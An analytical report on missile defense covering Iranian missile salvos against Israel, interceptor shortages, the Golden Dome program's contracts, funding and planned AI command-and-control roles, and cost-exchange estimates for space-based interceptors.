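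But the test strained the system even under highly favorable conditions. The agency's director said that the ship had to move to a better position and that the interceptor had to change course more than in any earlier test. The agency estimates that one SM-3 site could defend about a fourteenth of the area that the Alaska and California interceptors cover. The interceptor would probably have to launch and steer using data from distant radars to protect even that much. DOT&E reported that in February 2024 an SM-3 Block IIA also hit a medium-range target with countermeasures.

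### Iran's attacks on Israel

Iran has fired ballistic missiles at Israel in four major rounds. The table's April 2024 figures come from the American Physical Society. Its October 2024 figures come from two posts on Arms Control Wonk, a blog on weapons and arms control. *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* provides launch counts, and *A Firstful of Interceptors* analyzes video. The June 2025 launch figures come from *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025), by the Washington think tank JINSA, and from the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. The 2026 figures are the Israeli military's, as reported by The New Arab (2026) and in Arab News' *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted* (2026).

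| Attack | Missiles fired | Reported result | Who counted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 120 | 60–80% of those that did not malfunction intercepted | outside analysts |
| October 2024 | 180 to 200 | 165 still on course after the midcourse phase | an outside analyst, from video |
| June 2025 | 550 to 574 | 86% intercepted | Israeli Defense Ministry |
| 28 February to 8 April 2026 | about 650 | about 92% intercepted by 22 March | Israeli military |

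These rates are uncertain because they depend on how many missiles malfunctioned. In April 2024 about half of Iran's missiles failed by themselves, and counting them as interceptions would overstate the defense's success. *The Israel–Iran War*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, estimates the effect for June 2025, when 59 to 64 of about 550 missiles struck Israel. If a quarter of the missiles malfunctioned, the defense stopped 84 to 86 percent of the rest, close to the official figure. If half malfunctioned, as in 2024, it stopped only 77 to 79 percent.

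The video of the October 2024 attack shows 18 upper-layer interceptors leaving four Israeli sites. Even if each had destroyed a missile, about nine-tenths of the missiles would have been left for the lower layers. This is weak evidence of how accurate the interceptors were, but it shows how quickly a salvo can exceed the number of shots a defender is able or willing to take.

Iran also adapted during the 2026 war. About half of the missiles it fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. To stop these, Israel had to rely more on Arrow-3, which intercepts missiles above the atmosphere. According to the Jerusalem Post, JINSA found that 3 percent of Iranian missiles hit populated areas in the first two weeks, and about 27 percent did between 13 and 22 March. Israel reportedly let some missiles through to save interceptors. The military's 92 percent figure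 is an average over more than three weeks, so it does not show most of this decline.

Individual failures were sometimes deadly. Around 1 March, several interceptors missed a single missile, which killed nine people in the town of Beit Shemesh. Officials told Ynet (2026) that an Arrow interceptor would have had a significantly better chance of stopping it, but the air force had not fired one.

### Running out of interceptors

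The defenders used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Arms Control Wonk counted at least 39 launches of the Army's THAAD interceptor in June 2025, while CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the number above 150, plus about 80 SM-3s. Even the lower count exceeds the 32 THAAD interceptors the Pentagon planned to buy the following year. The Army has received no new ones since August 2023, and CSIS expects deliveries to resume by April 2027.

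The 2026 war used far more interceptors. By late July the United States had fired about 65 percent of its prewar Patriot interceptors, according to a CSIS analysis described by Army Times (2026), and Korte (2026) puts the remaining stock at 759 to 827. The THAAD figures are less certain. In the spring, The War Zone reported a CSIS estimate that the United States had fired 190 to 290 of about 400. In July CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 remained, which implies that fewer had been fired than it estimated in the spring, even though fighting had resumed. The actual inventories are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents and reports of use.

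The Heritage Foundation, which supports missile defense, gives the most pessimistic assessment. Its *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* calculates that the United States has less than 10 percent of the Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missile interceptors it would need in a long war with China, and would run out within days. Of these interceptors, only the SM-3 Block IIA has been tested against an intercontinental target, so the shortage does not directly weaken the defense of the American mainland. But that defense has only 44 interceptors, and an attack would leave no time to add more.

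### What software contributed

Every modern missile defense depends on software, because nobody could calculate hundreds of intercepts by hand. Israel had installed the newest version of Arrow only a week before the June 2025 war, according to JNS. During the fighting, the American command network passed tracking data between sensors and weapons. JINSA gives shared radar coverage and early warning much of the credit for the high interception rates of 2026. The Missile Defense Agency sent THAAD units new radar and fire control software in response to lessons from combat. DOT&E noted that those updates should still undergo proper operational testing.

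Public accounts rarely separate machine learning from ordinary programming. Advanced Object Classification, the partly machine-learned software for early-warning radars, is one of the few identifiable American cases. The Space Force evaluated it on the radar in Alaska in April and May 2025, using modeling and simulation. No government has published interception rates with and without particular software, so the effect of AI on these wars is unknown. Comparing the wars would not reveal it either, because Iran's warheads and the number of defending batteries also changed between them.

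### How much carries over to a nuclear attack

Interceptors can destroy ballistic missiles by colliding with them, which critics once dismissed as impossible. The Missile Defense Agency has counted 92 hits in 112 attempts since 2001 across its four main collision systems, or 82 percent, with an uncertainty of about 7 or 8 points either way. THAAD made its first combat interception in 2022. Interceptors have also worked in wars with Iran, so the complaint that they succeed only in staged tests no longer holds. Iran chose the timing, targets and size of each attack, though it gave advance warning in April 2024. It launched about 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the 2026 war, and the defenses kept working.

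That experience is good evidence that computers can guide interceptors into collisions, share tracks among several countries and assign targets under pressure. It is weaker evidence about defense against ICBMs. The missiles that Patriot and Israel's defenses have faced typically flew about 1,000 km at around 3 km per second, while an ICBM warhead travels at more than 7 km per second. The United States has more than 400 times Israel's area, so it could not pack its defenses nearly as densely. Many of the wartime interceptions also took place inside the atmosphere, where air resistance slows light decoys more than warheads, and no war has tested whether defenses can tell ICBM warheads from decoys in space.

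Conventional and nuclear attacks differ even more in how much failure a defender can tolerate. The 650 missiles fired at Israel in early 2026 killed 20 Israelis, and Israel kept fighting. If all of those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, a defense that stopped 92 percent of them would have let 52 through.

The 2026 war is also the closest real example of missile defense working alongside attacks on the enemy's launchers, as it would after a counterforce strike. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days. Iranian missile launches fell by 90 percent within a week, which made the defenders' job much easier. Yet Iran was still firing on the last night before the ceasefire, and it fired again when the fighting resumed. Conventional bombing is slower than a nuclear first strike, but a nuclear-armed state left with even a small part of Iran's remaining capacity could still retaliate.

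### Why nobody can rehearse the real battle

More tests would narrow the uncertainty about single shots, but no test can reproduce a full nuclear attack. Safety rules prevent the Missile Defense Agency from flying targets along the paths that enemy ICBMs would take, so it cannot test the complete chain of operational sensors and interceptors. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, which rules out a live test of how well radars and infrared seekers would work near such an explosion. DOT&E reports that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack under realistic conditions.

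Engineers therefore rely on simulation. In its report for 2024, DOT&E still judged the models inadequate for operational assessments and found that rivals were developing new threats faster than the agency could model them. That year the agency stopped funding a digital simulation of the entire system. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

AI could improve testing considerably. It could help write better simulations and run millions of battles in them, and cheaper manufacturing could make it possible to fly hundreds of real targets. The agency has begun moving toward more frequent tests. But the simulations and the test targets would still depend on guesses about the enemy's decoys.

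Every change to a missile defense, including what its software learns, makes earlier tests less relevant. The 20 test flights since 1999 already cover several kill vehicle designs. If engineers also retrained the targeting software every month, most of its test record would come from versions no longer in use. Freezing the software would keep that record valid, but it would also let the enemy study a version that doesn't change.

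Defenders in the Middle East could accept this problem because they had days or months between attacks to study what happened and correct their software. Americans defending against a Russian or Chinese second strike might have only one battle, lasting about half an hour, with no later attack in which to use a corrected version. David Parnas raised this objection to the SDI software in 1985.

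## Program records: what Golden Dome has ordered, built and given to AI

Golden Dome is the first American program since the Strategic Defense Initiative that is meant to stop attacks by every nuclear-armed rival, including Russia and China. By early December 2026, it had received about $24 billion in special funding and 12 companies were working on space-based interceptors for it, but no interceptor had flown. Its leaders want AI to help direct the defense.

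### The order of 27 January 2025

Executive Order 14186 commits the United States to protect its people and essential infrastructure from "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland" and to guarantee its own second strike. It covers ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." Obering (2026), in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, lists the parts it calls for:

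- cyberattacks, electronic warfare and other means of stopping missiles before launch
- space-based interceptors that destroy missiles in the boost phase and warheads in the midcourse phase
- an "underlayer" of interceptors on land and at sea
- satellites that track each missile from launch to destruction and check whether an interceptor hit it
- communications satellites that connect all of these

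Earlier policy was much narrower and relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the statute on national missile defense still matched the Pentagon's 2019 and 2022 reviews after Trump signed his order. Congress then rewrote the statute in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch*, the new text requires "a next-generation missile defense shield," so a future president could not scrap the program by executive order alone.

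The order's two aims need very different defenses. The United States keeps about 400 ICBMs in silos, so a defense that saved only one in ten would leave 40 for retaliation, in addition to the missiles on submarines. A defense can therefore let many warheads through and still preserve American retaliation, but not if it must protect every city from a Russian or Chinese attack.

### A smaller first stage

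On 20 May 2025 Trump said that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be complete by the end of his term, in January 2029. He chose General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force to run it. Novelly (2026) reports in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that the Pentagon then forbade officials to talk about the program.

By spring 2026 the official estimate had risen to $185 billion, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the completion date had moved to 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that its own notional design would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

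Guetlein explained the schedule publicly on 17 September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to finish a first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting equipment it already has. This stage is meant to stop both attacks by "rogue" states and "decapitation" attacks, surprise strikes on the leaders who could order retaliation. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors and communications.

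The first stage is much closer to the old policy of limited defense than to the order's promise to stop any attack. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike would make American retaliation more certain, but it would do little to stop Russian or Chinese retaliation against American cities.

The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's full design, and it has refused the Congressional Budget Office's requests for briefings. In January 2026 congressional appropriators complained that they had too little budget information to oversee the program (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*). Congress now requires an annual report on the threat, design, cost and schedule (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Outsiders still have to infer much of the design from contracts, budgets and speeches.

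### The contest to build interceptors

The Space Force awarded its first prototype contracts for space-based interceptors in November 2025. By April 2026 it had disclosed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. The companies include Anduril, Booz Allen Hamilton, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*).

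The agreements work like a prize competition with four milestones. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that all 12 companies had passed the first milestone, which covered designs and ground tests of components. The tests varied, with some companies moving data from sensors to interceptors and others demonstrating propulsion.

For the second milestone, companies must launch an interceptor to a designated location in space. These flights are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds and another $40 million to the first. If 12 teams succeeded, the payments would use almost half of the $3.2 billion.

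Reaching a chosen point is much easier than hitting a missile whose motors are still burning. In David Wright's calculations, the final correction toward an accelerating target accounts for much of an interceptor's weight. The second milestone, as publicly described, does not require that correction. Success in 2027 would show that companies can build and steer the vehicles, but it would not test the hardest part of the interception.

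Guetlein has not committed to buying the interceptors. He told lawmakers in 2026 that he did not yet know whether the program could produce them affordably and in large numbers. "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," he said. He suggested that midcourse interceptors could replace them. The defense would then again depend mostly on telling warheads from decoys, a problem that boost-phase interception is meant to avoid.

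### Money before and after the November elections

Most of Golden Dome's dedicated money came through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax bills by a simple majority. The table combines figures from the Arms Control Association, Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome approval forces Pentagon to define missile defense plan*, Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026), Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

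| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation law, July 2025 | $24.4 billion | Golden Dome and related work, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors |
| Regular defense budget, fiscal 2026 | about $36 billion | dozens of missile defense items, few of them labeled Golden Dome |
| Reconciliation request, fiscal 2027 | $17–18 billion | Golden Dome |
| Senate draft budget, fiscal 2027 | $9.4 billion | Golden Dome work from the reconciliation request |

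The $36 billion is a poor measure of new effort. Bloomberg Government suggests that the Pentagon was using "Golden Dome" as a catch-all label for missile defense work it had already planned.

Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (20 August 2026) reported that the program had legally committed 90% of its money. Guetlein had warned earlier that month that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority. In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune indicated that a second reconciliation bill was unlikely, so the program's funding was already in doubt before the elections.

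The Democrats' victory on 3 November worsened Golden Dome's funding prospects. In *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*, Demarest and Novelly (2026) called reconciliation a long shot for the next few months and impossible after that. The investment bank TD Cowen expected Congress to curb Golden Dome and other projects closely associated with Trump. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute expected lawmakers to keep the Pentagon on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely extends existing funding, into 2027.

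On 19 November Senate appropriators released a draft that would give Golden Dome a little more than half of what Trump had requested through reconciliation. The same day, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying the $350 billion reconciliation package was "not going to happen."

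The Senate committee was less opposed to the program than the size of the cut in its draft suggests. The committee, still led by Republicans, warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success, and it moved the remaining money into the regular budget to make funding more predictable. But the draft is not law, and DefenseScoop reported in August that further large tests depended on fiscal 2027 funding.

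### The work planned for AI

Guetlein has called command and control the program's "secret sauce," and his office has formed a consortium of nine companies to guide its development. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI. Public statements describe three main tasks for AI.

**Combining sensor data.** A satellite with an infrared camera sees a missile as a bright point, which gives its direction but not its distance. A second satellite elsewhere gives another direction, and the missile is where the two lines meet. If each satellite sees 100 missiles, there are 10,000 ways to pair a point in one image with a point in the other, and only 100 are correct. Geometry rules out most of the wrong pairs, but a few can look like real missiles. Software has to eliminate these false tracks within seconds, while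 the satellites and missiles keep moving.

The program is buying sensors for this work. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites from two companies for up to $1.75 billion, or nearly $49 million each (Dinner 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). The Space Force is also planning a network of laser-linked satellites to carry the data (Host 2026, *A Closer Look at the USSF’s Space Data Network Backbone*). Obering says current warning satellites can detect a launch and predict where the missile will land but cannot track it precisely enough to guide an interceptor.

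**Matching interceptors to targets.** Suppose interceptor A can reach missiles 1 and 2, while interceptor B can reach only missile 1. If A goes to missile 1 because that missile is closer, B has no other target it can reach, and missile 2 gets through. A coordinated defense sends A to missile 2 and B to missile 1. In a large attack, software would have to solve this problem for hundreds of missiles while satellites moved in and out of range.

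Obering expects there may be no time to consult a central command. He proposes that the interceptors share data directly and use AI to divide the targets, coordinate their attacks and reposition themselves to fill gaps. He cites as precedent a Ukrainian system that assigns targets to artillery and can get a gun firing within 35 to 40 seconds. That system shows that distributed targeting works in war, but the Ukrainian gunners decide for themselves whether to fire and usually get another chance if they miss.

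On 14 September 2026 Guetlein said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. Patrick Biltgen of Booz Allen had gone further in SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), calling the human "the weak point in the loop" and saying that some situations might require a "full auto mode." Booz Allen is competing to build the interceptors and would benefit if the Pentagon agreed, but the short boost phase does support his point because it leaves people little time to decide.

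### What the program has demonstrated

The program had held its first two large tests by August 2026, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes the program's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, as saying the tests were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein called the results very promising. Neither has disclosed how many targets the software tracked, how often it was right or how much of it used machine learning.

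Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that it has neglected its hardest problem. They searched the program's awards and found none for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon, a model to rehearse those rules or a test to prove them. More than 2,400 companies have qualified to compete for work under a separate Missile Defense Agency contract worth up to $151 billion. But they don't learn what the government wants by qualifying, and no company will build decision software at its own expense for a program that might lose its funding.

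The nine-company consortium may be doing some of this work out of public view. The Senate draft adds $170 million for air and missile defense software, compared with $32 billion for additional interceptors. Other accounts also fund software, but little in the draft suggests that Congress considers the decision system the main gap.

### Who may authorize a shot

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 classifies the decision to fire as an "inherently governmental function." According to Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*, the function covers targeting, launch authorization and engagement, and only federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform it. The same section bars the Pentagon from buying interceptions as a subscription service, apparently in response to proposals from SpaceX and other companies.

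This clearly prevents a contractor from deciding when to fire, but it is less clear whether a government official must approve every shot. An officer who switches the system to automatic could argue that this was the decision the law requires, and that the software only carried it out. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is open to a similar reading. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not explicitly require a person to approve each target.

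In practice, much depends on who may switch the system to automatic and when. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that a threat had accelerated, which targets the software would not engage, and what would happen once an enemy learned how to trigger the switch to automatic. They recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, and point to Israel's automated air-raid warnings as a model. But mistakenly destroying another country's rocket is more serious than sending people to shelters for a few minutes because of a false siren.

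### Firing at a peaceful launch

A rocket carrying a satellite and a missile carrying a warhead look much alike at first, since both rise almost vertically on a bright plume and then turn. Some are nearly the same machine. Russia, for example, has launched satellites on rockets derived from its SS-25 and SS-18 missiles. The clearest difference comes later, when a satellite launcher keeps accelerating to orbital speed. A boost-phase interceptor has to leave its orbit before this difference appears, often within about a minute of launch.

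Software could use other clues, since most space launches come from known sites and governments usually close airspace or warn ships beforehand. A system could also react only to a salvo. That would prevent most mistakes, but it would let through the one or two missiles that a rogue state might fire, which the first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to stop.

Even a low error rate could matter. China and Russia together made more than 80 orbital launches in 2024, some of them carrying astronauts. If the software mistook one launch in 1,000 for an attack and always fired automatically, it would shoot at a peaceful rocket about once every 12 years.

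Human approval in peacetime would greatly reduce that risk, but Guetlein's plan would add automation as a threat grew. In a crisis, a rival might launch satellites at short notice to replace lost ones, and might not announce the launches. Shooting one down could look like the start of a war. Excessive caution can also be deadly. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three soldiers at an American base in Jordan. It arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

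### The distance from a Russian or Chinese second strike

Nothing the program has bought so far threatens either country's ability to retaliate. The first stage relies mainly on existing weapons, and the only ones deployed to protect the mainland from ICBMs are the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Obering describes plans for 20 more, for a total of 64, which is enough for 13 to 16 objects at four or five shots each. The new interceptors will carry several kill vehicles each, which should raise the number, but Russia keeps nearly 1,600 warheads on its deployed land- and submarine-based missiles.

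The space-based layer is even further from that goal. Its 12 contractors have done only ground tests of components. Scoles points out that even the 7,800 interceptors in the Congressional Budget Office's notional design would not be meant to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike.

Obering wants to defeat everything North Korea or Iran might fire, but against Russia and China he wants only enough capacity to make an attacker doubt that a strike would succeed. Space-based interceptors would help by destroying part of a large salvo before other layers engaged it. A defense could create that doubt and still let through far more warheads than any government would accept.

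The tracking satellites and command software could eventually matter more than the first interceptors. Satellites could observe missiles releasing their warheads over western China, and any larger shield would need the same data links and targeting software. A state with a large AI lead could improve the software quickly and upload it to satellites already in orbit. The state would still have to build and launch thousands of interceptors, and the Pentagon has not decided to buy any beyond prototypes.

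## Cost estimates and the price of one more missile

General Guetlein has said he will not put space-based interceptors into production unless they are affordable. Against Russia or China, affordability depends partly on how the rival responds, because it can counter more interceptors by buying missiles, decoys or anti-satellite weapons. Analysts compare the two sides' spending with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to offset one more attacking weapon, divided by that weapon's cost. At a ratio of 3, the defender spends $3 for every $1 the attacker spends.

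### Nitze's criterion

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set the standard test in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. He said that new defenses had to work, survive attack and be "cost effective at the margin." By the third condition, according to his explanation quoted in *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow 2022), he meant that adding to the defense had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add to its offense. In 1986 he clarified that the cost comparison included countermeasures as well as extra missiles. A defense meets the third condition if its cost-exchange ratio is below 1.

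The cost "at the margin" is the cost of the next unit, excluding money already spent. In *ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles*, Roger Speed estimated that adding one more satellite to the Brilliant Pebbles defense would cost about $2 million, including launch. Dividing the entire $55 billion cost of the first phase by its 4,600 satellites gives an average of about $12 million each. A fair comparison of offense and defense has to use the same kind of cost, marginal or average, for both.

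RAND, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, made the first detailed calculation for SDI between 1984 and 1986. Donohue, who led the work, writes in *Star Wars* (1994) that the program's managers considered cost analysis premature and largely prohibited it. His team assumed that the defense could respond within 50 seconds of a launch and tell warheads from light decoys. Even so, the ratio was between 1.5 and 5.8, with the higher values for defenses meant to protect 90 percent of the targets under attack. The team then considered possible technical breakthroughs and found that only very light interceptors had a chance of passing Nitze's test.

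Supporters disputed such findings. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics claimed. It singled out a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the shield, calling it extreme. A Los Alamos study, *Near-term boost-phase defense sensitivities*, found that the defense had an adequate cost margin if everything performed as planned, but would lose it if the interceptors performed worse or the sensors cost more.

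### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had no access to Golden Dome's design, so it designed its own system to do roughly what Trump's executive order called for. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), published on 12 May, estimates that developing, building and operating that system for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, said in August that his staff had sized the system to defend against a fairly large North Korean attack or a modest Russian or Chinese one. They mostly used existing systems as a baseline, because the costs of those systems are known.

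Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* describes the four layers of interceptors:

- 7,800 satellites that could attack up to ten ICBMs launched almost together, and also hypersonic gliders
- three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, like those now in Alaska and California or their planned replacements
- four sites with 48 SM-3 Block IIA interceptors each
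- 35 regional sites with THAAD, Patriot and the Navy's SM-6, for protecting particular areas

The three long-range sites would hold 180 interceptors, four times as many as the United States has now. If operators still fired four or five at each object, they could engage 36 to 45 objects.

The space-based layer accounts for $743 billion of the total. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation that the satellites must orbit only 300 to 500 km up to reach missiles in time, where the thin upper atmosphere drags them down within about five years. The United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year and buy roughly 30,000 over two decades, about three-quarters of them as replacements. Interceptors on the ground can last 20 years or more, and crews can maintain and upgrade them.

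Without the space-based interceptors, CBO's total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*. About $90 billion of that would pay for satellites that detect and track missiles. But the cheaper system would not meet the executive order's requirements.

### What it costs to engage one more missile

CBO's figures for engaging ten missiles work out to 780 satellites and about $74 billion per missile. In CBO's example, the defense fires two interceptors at each missile, so 20 satellites have to be within reach at the right moment. That is one satellite in 390, and the rest are over other parts of the world.

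The $74 billion price applies to one more missile in the largest salvo the defense has to stop from a single area. The same constellation passes over North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, and the satellites within reach of one country at a given moment are mostly different from those within reach of another far away. The constellation could therefore engage about ten missiles from each of two distant regions at once. If a rival builds a new missile thousands of kilometers from its other launch sites, the defender may not have to buy anything.

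It is also an average that includes development costs. If each extra missile in the salvo requires another 780 satellites, the marginal cost is about 3,000 satellites over 20 years, including replacements, or $66 billion at CBO's price of $22 million each. Mass production would lower the price somewhat. Engineers often assume a "90 percent learning curve," on which unit cost drops by 10 percent each time total production doubles. But doubling the salvo doubles the number of satellites, so the total cost would still rise by about 80 percent.

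Engaging all 110 missiles from China's silo field at Hami in a second strike would take, at CBO's ratio, about 86,000 satellites and $7.3 trillion over 20 years. The formula that Stein and colleagues use, with a 30-second release time, gives 54,000 satellites for two shots at each missile, which would cost about $4.6 trillion at the same prices and replacement rate. A successful first strike would reduce the defender's costs far more than any likely discount. If only ten of Hami's missiles survived, a constellation of about the size CBO describes might be enough to engage them, though China also has missiles on trucks and submarines.

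### Why the estimates differ so much

Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has published the main independent estimates of Golden Dome's cost. In September 2025 he priced six possible versions of the system. Defence Industry Europe's *American Enterprise Institute report warns Golden Dome missile defence project could cost* quotes his conclusion that the price depends on how much territory the system covers, which threats it must stop and how many, and how much damage it must withstand. He found that small changes in any of these could change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

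| Estimate | Period | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 10 years | $185 billion | Golden Dome's actual design, mostly secret |
| Harrison, cheapest version | 20 years | about $250 billion | limited defense |
| CBO, without space-based interceptors | 20 years | $448 billion | three surface layers, sensors and command systems |
| Harrison, middle version | 20 years | about $1 trillion | five missiles in boost phase, 50 hypersonic gliders and 50 warheads in midcourse |
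| CBO, full system | 20 years | $1.2 trillion | ten missiles in boost phase, plus the surface layers |
| Harrison, most expensive version | 20 years | $3.6 trillion | robust defense against all threats |

Even the most expensive version of Golden Dome would not be 100 percent effective, and projected inflation would raise its price to $4.4 trillion, according to the *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

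The different time periods explain only part of the gap between CBO's estimate and the Pentagon's. Half of CBO's 20-year total is about $600 billion, and the first ten years would probably cost more than half, because that is when the government would develop and build the system. Accounting may explain some of the rest. CBO suggests that the Pentagon might buy many interceptors through the ordinary budgets of the Army, Navy and other services, outside the Golden Dome account.

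Harrison thinks the gap is mainly due to scope. He told Defense One that a gap this large "can only mean one thing": the administration is not building what the order described. In his view, $185 billion would buy an incremental improvement on today's defense. CBO's numbers are consistent with this, because half the cost of its system without space-based interceptors is $224 billion, fairly close to the Pentagon's figure.

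"They're not estimating what we're building," Guetlein said two days after CBO's report appeared, according to The Washington Times (2026). He argued that outside analysts multiply the cost of older systems, which use early-2000s technology designed to protect small areas. He expects AI, advanced computing and directed energy to reduce the cost of each interception. He also said CBO had not asked his office for information, but Mosher says CBO requested briefings and never got them.

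Guetlein's objection is strongest for the surface layers, where CBO relied on the prices of existing weapons. A design with fewer regional sites or cheaper interceptors could cost much less. The objection is weaker for the space-based layer, which accounts for most of the cost, because nobody has deployed such a weapon and CBO had no existing system whose price it could multiply. CBO's figure of 7,800 satellites depends mainly on orbits, interceptor speed and the size of the salvo. Mosher agreed that new technology might eventually lower the cost of some space-based parts, but said that high-energy lasers in space were not ready for the near term.

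Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also questioned CBO's assumptions about the number and types of space-based interceptors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that CBO does not know the program's real cost but deserves credit for admitting it. He added that no air defense can protect a whole country all the time. If Golden Dome isn't meant to do that, the price of nationwide coverage is of little use in estimating the program's cost, although the executive order called for such coverage.

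CBO's estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the interceptors the Pentagon might put in space for the midcourse phase, and The War Zone notes that protecting the satellites from attack could raise the cost. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Responsible Statecraft that the defense might need as many as 1,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile fired.

The companies that want to build the interceptors quote much smaller totals, mainly because they propose far fewer satellites. According to Wright, Booz Allen Hamilton offered to develop and deploy the 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of Brilliant Swarms for $25 billion. That is $12.5 million to $25 million per satellite, close to CBO's estimate of $22 million. Wright objected that the satellites were too few and too light to work as a missile defense.

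### What cheaper launch has changed

Launch was once one of the largest costs of any defense in space. Speed estimated in 1990 that a Titan IV rocket could put a satellite into the right orbit for about $6,700 a pound, or $14,800 per kilogram. At that price, launching 2,000 of the 855 kg satellites in Wright's most favorable boost-phase design would have cost about $25 billion in 1990 dollars. At the $500 per kilogram that CBO assumes, the same launches would cost less than $1 billion. CBO's assumed price is below today's typical prices, but CBO thinks new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship can achieve it.

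Cheaper launch has already brought down the official estimates. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) describes two older studies, used by CBO as a baseline, that put the 20-year cost at $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors and $831 billion for 2,000. Launch accounted for 40 to 44 percent of those totals. *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* (Erwin, 2025) reports that CBO's 2025 update lowered the range to between $161 billion and $542 billion. The older designs could stop only one or two North Korean missiles, so even the updated range comes to at least $80 billion per missile. CBO's newer design costs slightly less per missile, but its total is higher because it has to engage ten missiles.

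Further cuts in launch prices would save much less. At $500 per kilogram, launch is under 5 percent of the cost of CBO's space-based layer, so free launch would save less than $40 billion out of $743 billion. The satellites now account for nearly all the expense. Cheap launch might still help indirectly by letting designers use heavier, cheaper parts, but it does not change how many satellites the defender needs or how soon the atmosphere brings them down.

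Harrison therefore objects even to building prototypes. He argues that flying a few interceptors might show that they work and improve the technology, but it cannot show whether the defense can grow as fast as the threat, because that depends on orbital mechanics. "SBIs do not scale," he told Defense One, referring to space-based interceptors.

### What the attacker pays

Speed assumed in 1990 that an ICBM probably cost $50 million to $100 million. Consumer prices have risen about two and a half times since then, so that is roughly $125 million to $250 million today. Actual Russian and Chinese prices could be quite different, partly because labor costs less there. If the defender has to spend $66 billion on satellites to engage one more missile from the same field, the cost-exchange ratio is between about 260 and 530. Silos, crews and warheads add to the attacker's costs, but even if they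 quadrupled the price, the ratio would be at least 66.

To break even against a $250 million missile, the defender could pay at most about $83,000 for each of the 3,000 satellites, including launch. Launching one 855 kg satellite at $500 per kilogram would cost about $430,000, so a defense with these numbers would fail Nitze's test even if the satellites themselves cost nothing.

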